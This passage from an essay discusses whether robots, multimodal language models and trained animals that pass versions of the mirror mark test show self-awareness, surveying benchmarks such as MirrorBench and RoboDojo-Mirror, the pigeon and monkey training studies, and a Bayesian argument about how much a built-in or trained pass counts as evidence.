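The robots run on spiking neural networks, whose units exchange brief timed pulses somewhat as brain cells do. During training, each robot's network links the angle of its own arm to the angles that its camera detects. A link between two units changes according to the timing of their pulses, so pairings that keep recurring should end up with stronger links than those that occur by chance. During the test, the network predicts how the robot's movement should look and compares this with the movements in the mirror. The reflection that fits best counts as the robot's own. Zeng and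 colleagues report that the robots pass but give no success rate.

This resembles contingency testing, except that the robots move at random because they are programmed to, not to check anything. There is also no mark, and the robot does nothing further with its answer. The Nao and these three robots therefore perform different halves of the task.

*Body Discovery of Embodied AI* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2025) turned movement matching into a statistical experiment, run entirely in simulation. The program has a set of control signals but no information about what they control. It sends the signals in random order, mixed with periods of no signal, and records how every object in the room changes. If an object changes more after a signal than chance would explain, the program counts it as part of its body.

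In four of the tasks the room contains a mirror, and the program must find both its bodies and their reflections. Under the strictest statistical threshold, it classified 87% of objects correctly when the body was a robotic arm, and 98% to nearly 100% when it was a group of robotic dogs, drones or lights. Sun and colleagues consider this a partial pass of the mirror test. But the program reads the objects' positions and states directly instead of interpreting images. More importantly, it is scored as correct when it lists a reflection together with the body. It finds what responds to its signals but doesn't distinguish the body from its reflection, as mirror self-recognition requires.

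### Reasoning in words

A third approach uses inner speech instead of movement matching. In *Robot passes the mirror test by inner speech*, Pipitone and Chella (2021) convert a robot's signals into symbols, and the robot talks to itself about them until it concludes whether the robot in the mirror is itself. They based this on psychological work that connects inner speech with self-reflection. *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech* (Chella, Pipitone and colleagues, 2020) had already set out an architecture for such a robot. Alain Morin, one of its co-authors, later objected to the claim that wrasses have private self-awareness.

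The robot's self-talk makes its reasoning easy to follow, and unlike the Nao, the robot states a conclusion about identity. However, that conclusion depends on the symbols the robot reasons with, and if the builders decide which signals become which symbols and what follows from them, they have done much of the recognising themselves.

| System | What the builders supplied | What the system learned | What it had to do |
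|---|---|---|---|
| Qbo | The name for the reflection | What the reflection looks like | Name its reflection |
| Nico | The geometry of cameras and mirrors | How its arm positions relate to its camera view | Locate things in space from reflections |
| Nao (Hoffmann and colleagues) | The assumption that the reflection is its own; examples of correct reaches | The look of its face; which joint angles go with which mark position | Reach for a mark on its face |
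| Three identical robots (Zeng and colleagues) | Random arm movements; a rule for comparing prediction and sight | How its arm angle relates to the angle it sees | Pick out its own reflection |
| Body discovery (Sun and colleagues) | The state of every object; a statistical test | Which objects respond to which signals | List its bodies and their reflections |

### Language models with a simulated body

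A pass would mean something different in a system that nobody had designed for mirrors. *MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 multimodal language models, which take in images as well as text. Each model controlled a hand in a simulated scene containing a mirror and a human or robot body with a mark on it. At every step, the model saw a new image and moved the hand in one of six directions. It succeeded if the hand came close enough to the mark in at most ten steps more than the minimum needed.

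The scenes stayed the same across four levels, while the instructions told the model less and less:

- At level 0, they mentioned the mirror and supplied a template for reasoning about it.
- At level 1, they mentioned the mirror but gave no template.
- At level 2, they left out the mirror.
- At level 3, they also left out the fact that the mark was on the model's own body.

Human players reached the mark every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, reached it in 50% of scenes at level 0, 9% at level 1 and none at level 2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached it in 44% of scenes at level 0, 24% at level 1 and none at higher levels. At level 3, the only one that resembles Gallup's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 3% of scenes and every other model in none. Random movement succeeded in 1.5% of scenes overall, so Gemini's 3% may be luck.

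On a combined score that also gives credit for getting closer, humans averaged 0.97, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44 and random movement 0.17. All eleven open-weight models scored below random movement. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that the models keep steering the hand towards the body in the mirror instead of the real one, a systematic error that random movement does not make.

These models were already old when the benchmark appeared in April 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. A month later, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, some of them newer, on an easier task without a mark. The model steers a body around a simulated room and sees through its eyes, so it never sees the body's colour directly. The room contains an unlabelled mirror and several coloured cubes, and the model has to go to the cube that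 matches its body's colour.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right cube in 90% of runs, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 71% and GPT 5.1 in 52%. But when Ziliotto and colleagues took the mirror away, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still chose correctly in 52% of runs, although nothing in view could reveal the colour. They attribute this to guessing or some shortcut, so part of the 90% may not come from the mirror. GPT 5.1 scored much lower with the mirror, but removing it lowered its score by a similar amount, 33 points compared with 38 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

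In another condition, the instructions included a false statement about the body's colour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to 14% even though it looked in the mirror in every run, while GPT 5.1 stayed at 52%. The reflection therefore had little influence on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it conflicted with a sentence of text. The model may still have been able to read the mirror, since a model that relies on its instructions has some reason to prefer them to an unlabelled reflection. The models' own statements were unreliable. In 62% of runs in the ordinary condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a body colour before it had seen the mirror.

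### Robot arms that reach for reflections

The most recent results come from *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in late November. Its benchmark, RoboDojo-Mirror, measures whether simulated robot arms can still do ordinary jobs, such as stacking blocks and folding clothes, when there are mirrors in the scene. Despite the title, nobody marked a robot, and none of the tasks concerns the robot's body. The benchmark compares five policies, the programs that turn camera images into movements. Four are models trained for robots, and the fifth is GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, which moved the arms by calling a software tool.

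The table gives the percentage of successful trials over eight tasks. Each figure comes from 120 trials, or 40 for GPT-6 Astra.

| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5 | 21.7 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| VPP2 | 72.5 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 27.5 |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7 | 15.8 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 |

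An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so Liu and colleagues repeated the trials of WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 with matte panels of the same shape. They stress that the mirrors caused more failures than the panels, but their counts also imply that most of the drop in success with a single mirror came from the obstruction. WALL-OSS succeeded in about 26% of trials with one matte panel, hardly more than its 22% with one mirror. Reflections mattered more when there were two mirrors. WALL-OSS succeeded in about 34% of trials with two panels and 15% with two mirrors, and Awomo-0.5 in about 39% and 7%.

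The clearest errors occurred with the mirrored tabletop, which adds no obstacle. In three grasping tasks, VPP2's success rate fell from 98% to 4%, and in 96% of the mirrored trials it closed its gripper on empty space and lifted. Some of this could be a reaction to any unfamiliar surface, because there was no control with an unfamiliar matte tabletop. Two other policies on a physical robot arm showed the same pattern. For example, π0.5's success rate fell from 77.5% without a mirror to 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% with a mirrored tabletop.

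GPT-6 Astra lost far less than the others, about 11 percentage points on average, although it bumped into the upright mirrors more often than any of them. It had more trouble when it needed the mirror. In one experiment, the task was to cover blocks with cups while a panel hid both from the main camera but left their reflections visible. GPT-6 Astra touched the cups in every trial but finished the task in only one of five, and a hint about the mirror did not help. WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 never finished the task.

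Monkeys can learn to tell reflected food from real food. The four robot policies often failed at a similar task, but Liu and colleagues gave them no training with mirrors.

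## Whether a trained or built-in pass counts as evidence

Every robot that has passed some version of the test had help from its builders. Some animals have had comparable help. Since 1981, researchers have trained pigeons and monkeys to pass the mark test, and psychologists have argued over whether such a pass counts as evidence. Most of their arguments also apply to robots.

### Pigeons with two lessons

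In 1981 Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and the behaviourist B. F. Skinner reported that three pigeons had passed the mirror test. Epstein and Koerner (1986), in *The Self-Concept and Other Daemons*, describe the ten days of training, which had two parts. In the first part, with no mirror present, the researchers stuck blue dots on parts of each bird's body that it could see, and gave it food for pecking them. Pigeons do not ordinarily peck themselves, but by the end of this part each bird would scan its body, find the dot and peck it.

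The researchers then added a mirror and rewarded pecks at blue dots on the walls and floor. They shortened each dot's appearance to a brief flash, then flashed it only while the bird was facing the mirror, so the bird had to turn round and peck where the dot had been. The birds spent less than 15 hours with the mirror and never saw a dot on their own bodies in it.

For the test, each bird had a dot on its breast and a white bib round its neck. A bird standing upright could just see the dot in the mirror, but the bib hid the dot when it lowered its head. No bird pecked at the dot during three minutes without the mirror. When the researchers uncovered the mirror, all three birds began to bob and peck within seconds towards the part of the bib that covered the dot. Observers scoring the videotapes counted 29 such responses in three minutes, although the birds got no food for them. One bird also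 wore the bib without a dot and made no such responses.

Epstein concluded that a pass comes from combining two learned skills, touching marks on one's body and using a mirror to find things. On this view, chimpanzees and children learn both skills before they pass, but without being taught. For example, a chimpanzee that has stopped threatening its reflection may happen to clean its teeth while looking at the mirror. It sees its hand move and feels the food come loose, and it gradually learns to use the image to move more effectively.

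This account doesn't require a self-concept, and Epstein and Koerner thought the term explained nothing, because psychologists infer a self-concept from the touching and then use it to explain the touching. This is like attributing a liquid's slow flow to its viscosity. Epstein and Koerner claimed only to have shown that their account is plausible, and wrote that it would be "folly" to assume that chimpanzees must learn in the same way as pigeons.

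Monkeys are a problem for the two-skill account. They investigate marks they can see directly and can use a mirror to find hidden objects, yet they fail the mark test. Anderson and Gallup also cite capuchins trained to touch visible marks on their bodies, which still did not use their reflections to find marks on their faces. Epstein answered that monkeys move too fast to learn easily how their movements match the image. If so, better mirror training should make them pass, and a later experiment tested this.

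Critics also doubt the pigeon result. De Waal wrote in 2019 that it had "proven impossible to replicate", but the record is mixed. In 1982 Roger Thompson and two colleagues tried with two pigeons and gave up on one after nearly a year of training. Epstein and Koerner blamed the training, and reported that Thompson had told them he had "no doubt" about the original result. They also cited an unpublished replication by C. D. Cheney in which all four birds passed. A later attempt failed. *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)* reports that the pigeons in that attempt directed less behaviour at themselves when a mirror was present.

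More recently, Uchino and Watanabe trained pigeons to peck a mark in the chamber and then on their own bodies. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* reports that the birds then responded to the mark, and a summary by Behaviorist Book Club lists two birds and a positive result. Pigeons seem able to pass after training, though the training is hard to get right and every sample has been tiny.

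### Monkeys and a laser

In 2015 Liangtang Chang, Neng Gong and colleagues in Shanghai reported that they had trained rhesus monkeys to pass the mirror test. They restrained each monkey in front of a mirror, shone an irritating laser on its face, and gave it food when it touched the spot. According to Live Science's *Can Monkeys Learn to Recognize Themselves in the Mirror?*, they later switched to a weaker laser that the monkey could see but not feel. Scientific American's *Monkeys Seem to Recognize Their Reflections* reports that after 12 to 38 days of training, five of the seven monkeys used the mirror to touch an odourless mark on their faces; untrained monkeys failed the test.

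The monkeys then did things that nobody had taught them. Most touched the mark and looked at or smelled their fingers, as Gallup's chimpanzees had done. Some seemed to use a mirror in the cage to explore parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see. Gong said the effect lasted at least a year. He concluded that monkeys have the neural "hardware" for self-recognition but need training to acquire the "software".

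Gallup was unimpressed and asked whether people who had been taught the answers to an IQ test would be more intelligent. He bet that he could train a pigeon to pick the right answers on a graduate entrance exam. De Waal compared the monkeys to one taught to type "to be or not to be". He held that only an untrained response to the first mark the animal finds with a mirror counts. Anderson and Gallup (2015), in *Mirror self-recognition*, reviewed the attempts to "engineer" passes and still found no compelling evidence that any monkey recognises itself. *Wild recognition* (2025), which gave the mark test to wild baboons, also uses spontaneous self-directed behaviour as its criterion.

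Touching a mark is evidence that an animal understands something about the mirror, because it would otherwise have little reason to do it. A food reward gives it another reason. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a subject trained with rewards may learn to reach for the mark without identifying itself or noticing anything new about its face. De Waal cites evidence that this happened with the trained monkeys, which also touched marks on walls and on other monkeys.

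That evidence shows that the monkeys had learned to touch marks in general. It does not explain why they examined unmarked parts of themselves, which they had never been rewarded for doing. Annika Paukner, who studies primate behaviour, said of this in Popular Science's *The test used to see if animals are self-aware*, "That's what I would expect to see from a great ape". Gallup could reply that the monkeys had learned that touching themselves near a mirror earned rewards, and so did it more.

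Gong's group answered the criticism with another experiment, published in 2017 and described by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. This time, instead of training the monkeys on their faces, the researchers taught them to touch a spot of light that fell on a board beside them and was visible only in the mirror. When the light later fell on their faces, all three trained monkeys reached for it, and they later passed the mark test. The design resembles Epstein's, and the result is what his account predicts. According to a summary from the Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai, animals may fail because they cannot link what they see in a mirror to where they feel their bodies to be, not because they lack bodily self-consciousness.

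*Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque* describes a smaller study, with only one Japanese macaque. An experimenter touched her and moved her limbs while she sat before a full-length mirror. The experimenter sometimes gave her food to keep her calm, but never as a reward for touching herself. She later touched a laser spot that she could see only in the mirror, and groomed parts of her body that she could not see directly.

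These results make it hard to defend rejecting every pass that follows training. Gallup's chimpanzees had also learned from ten days with a mirror, and the two without that experience ignored the dye. A pass is weaker evidence when the animal was rewarded for the very response that the test counts. Behavior that nobody rewarded is better evidence, and the trained monkeys showed some. But the results support only the inference that the monkeys used the mirror to inspect their bodies. They give no new reason to infer self-awareness from that inspection, an inference Heyes had disputed separately.

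### Applying both views to robots

The pass by the Nao that reached for post-it notes does not count as evidence under de Waal's rule. Its builders guided its arm to the right places by hand, which teaches the answer even more directly than giving it food would have. Hoffmann and colleagues had written that responses should be spontaneous, so their robot also fails the standard they set for animals.

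The more generous standard depends on what the robot can do beyond its training. The researchers trained the Nao to reach only for its face and warn that a mark placed elsewhere could produce "interpolated or undesired reaching behaviors". The monkeys turned to unmarked parts of their bodies, but the network that chooses the Nao's reach has only about 85 adjustable values and no way to do this.

Epstein's view fits the Nao better. The robot can touch a mark on its face by combining a few separately trained skills, none of which is a self-concept. As with the pigeons, this shows that such an explanation is possible, but not that it is true of chimpanzees, whose arms are not moved to their eyebrows hundreds of times before the test.

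Wittek, Matsui and colleagues (2021), in *Mirror Self-Recognition in Pigeons*, propose that self-recognition requires at least two independent abilities: detecting that another body moves in time with one's own, and understanding that the reflection is oneself. They think pigeons have the first but not the second. Like the pigeons, the three identical robots that picked out their reflections by movement showed only the first ability.

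### One standard for chimpanzees and robots

Someone might still object that if touching the mark shows self-awareness in a chimpanzee, it must also show self-awareness in a robot, and that anyone who denies this is prejudiced against machines. Kohda's group made the same argument for fish.

The argument confuses two meanings of "the same standard". It could mean drawing the same conclusion from the same behaviour, whatever produced it, or it could mean always weighing evidence by comparing how likely the behaviour would be if the subject were self-aware with how likely it would be if the subject were not. Only under the first meaning must we credit the robot with self-awareness, and nobody applies that standard consistently. For example, a teacher gives more credit to a pupil who worked out the correct answer than to one who had the answer sheet.

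Under the second meaning, a chimpanzee's pass is more informative than a purpose-built robot's. Nobody knows in detail what happens in a chimpanzee when it reaches for its eyebrow, so the reach is a clue to the mechanism. The robot's builders already know why it reaches, because they chose the goal, the training data and the steps between camera and arm. Watching the arm move adds little to what they know.

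Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that, before the test, we give an animal a 10% chance of being self-aware, and that a self-aware animal passes 70% of the time. By Bayes's rule, the probability that an animal that passes is self-aware is

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × f)

where f is the chance that an animal without self-awareness passes anyway. If f is 5%, then out of 1,000 such animals, 70 of the 100 self-aware ones pass and so do 45 of the other 900. A pass therefore raises the probability to 70 out of 115, or about 61%. If f is 35%, then 315 of the 900 pass as well, and the probability rises only to 70 out of 385, or about 18%.

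Suppose a robot also starts with a 10% probability of being self-aware, but its builders have made it pass with 95% probability whether or not it is. Out of 1,000 such robots, 95 of the 100 self-aware ones pass, and so do 855 of the other 900. The probability that a robot that passes is self-aware is 95 out of 950, which is still 10%. A failure would also leave the probability at 10%, and would be evidence only of an engineering fault.

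| Subject | Chance of passing if self-aware | Chance of passing if not | Probability of self-awareness after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, few other ways to pass | 70% | 5% | 61% |
| Animal, many other ways to pass | 70% | 35% | 18% |
| Robot built to pass | 95% | 95% | 10% |

Much of the dispute about animals is over how likely they are to pass without recognising themselves. Heyes's anaesthetic hypothesis, Gallup's parasite explanation for the wrasse and the complaint about trained monkeys all imply that this is more likely than the experimenters think. Giving a pass less weight when it could easily happen without self-recognition is not prejudice against robots, because the same rule applies to animals. It would discount a pass by a chimpanzee that had been rewarded for touching marks, and would give real weight to one by a robot that reached for a mark when nobody had prepared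 it to.

The example leaves the 10% estimate that the robot is self-aware unchanged, and a person who starts at 60% stays at 60%, so it does not show that the robot lacks self-awareness. The example also depends on the assumption that builders can make a robot pass just as easily without self-awareness as with it. Anyone who thinks the parts needed for a pass amount to self-awareness will reject that assumption.

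### The self-model as a modest self-awareness

Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, holds such a view. His group put a robot arm in a circle of five cameras and let it move for about three hours while a neural network learned to predict what space the arm would occupy after any given command. According to Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022), this self-model was accurate to about 1% of the robot's workspace. The arm used it to reach targets, avoid obstacles, and detect and compensate for damage to itself.

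Lipson called self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness", but "trivial compared to that of humans". He had told Quanta Magazine in 2019 that self-awareness "is not a black-and-white thing". In his view, it begins with questions such as where one's hand is about to move, and grows as a system can imagine itself further into the future. Columbia Engineering's *Robots and the Search for Universal Intelligence* describes a later study in which a robot learned a model of its body from a short video taken by a single ordinary camera. The researchers called this ability "Kinematic Self-Awareness". Chella and Pipitone, who gave a robot inner speech, have also described their aim as self-awareness.

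This view has an advantage because engineers can find, measure and damage a self-model, whereas psychologists have argued for half a century about what a self-concept is. In Columbia Engineering's *Unshackling Robots*, Lipson says that robots "force us to translate these vague notions into concrete algorithms and mechanisms". The view also fits de Waal's idea that self-awareness comes in degrees and that every animal needs some of it.

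If a robot's self-awareness depends on its self-model, the mirror test has almost no role in establishing it. Researchers would instead examine the model and how the robot uses it, and a pass would be at most a demonstration. Lipson's arm has a self-model but has not taken a mark test. The Nao's small self-model is the network that predicts its face, which it would still have if it never reached for the mark.

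The word also means much less on this view than it did for Gallup. Knowing what space one's body fills is close to the "body concept" that Heyes was willing to grant to nearly any animal that can walk round a tree. Lipson thinks the rest is a matter of predicting further ahead. That is doubtful, because the thought Boyle describes, "that's me", requires identifying a thing in the world as oneself, and a robot could predict its own movements for a week without doing so.

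Some of the disagreement is only about words. Michigan Public's *'Self-aware' robots can learn complex tasks by watching humans* (April 2026) reported on Swiss robot arms that watch a person toss a ball into a container and then do it themselves, adjusting for their own shape and position. Susan Schneider, who studies artificial intelligence at Florida Atlantic University, called the learning impressive but said it did not mean the robot had "full-blown consciousness or inner awareness". By consciousness she meant the felt quality of experience. Lipson's claim about self-models doesn't contradict this, since a system might represent its body accurately without feeling anything.

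### Systems that have read about the test

The reply that the mechanism is already known does not apply to language models. Nobody designed the models in MirrorBench to find marks in mirrors, and their developers cannot trace a success to a part built for that purpose, so the models' behaviour, like an animal's, is a clue to an unknown mechanism. But these models learned from human writing, which includes many descriptions of people looking in mirrors and of the mark test itself.

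The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews have raised a similar worry about sentience, the capacity to have feelings. Researchers look for behavioural markers of sentience in animals, such as tending a wound. A system trained on human text can reproduce these markers because people have written so much about their feelings, even if it lacks whatever the markers indicate in an animal. Sentience differs from self-awareness, but the same reasoning applies. In terms of the example above, the training text raises f by an unknown amount.

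The task with coloured cubes gives some support to this worry, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 often named its body's colour before it had seen the mirror. A person would usually look before saying "my body is red".

MirrorBench leaves hints out of the instructions at its hardest level, but a model can still use what it learned from its training text. A pass would be much stronger evidence if that text contained nothing about mirrors or mark tests, but the models tested so far are ordinary commercial and open-weight ones.
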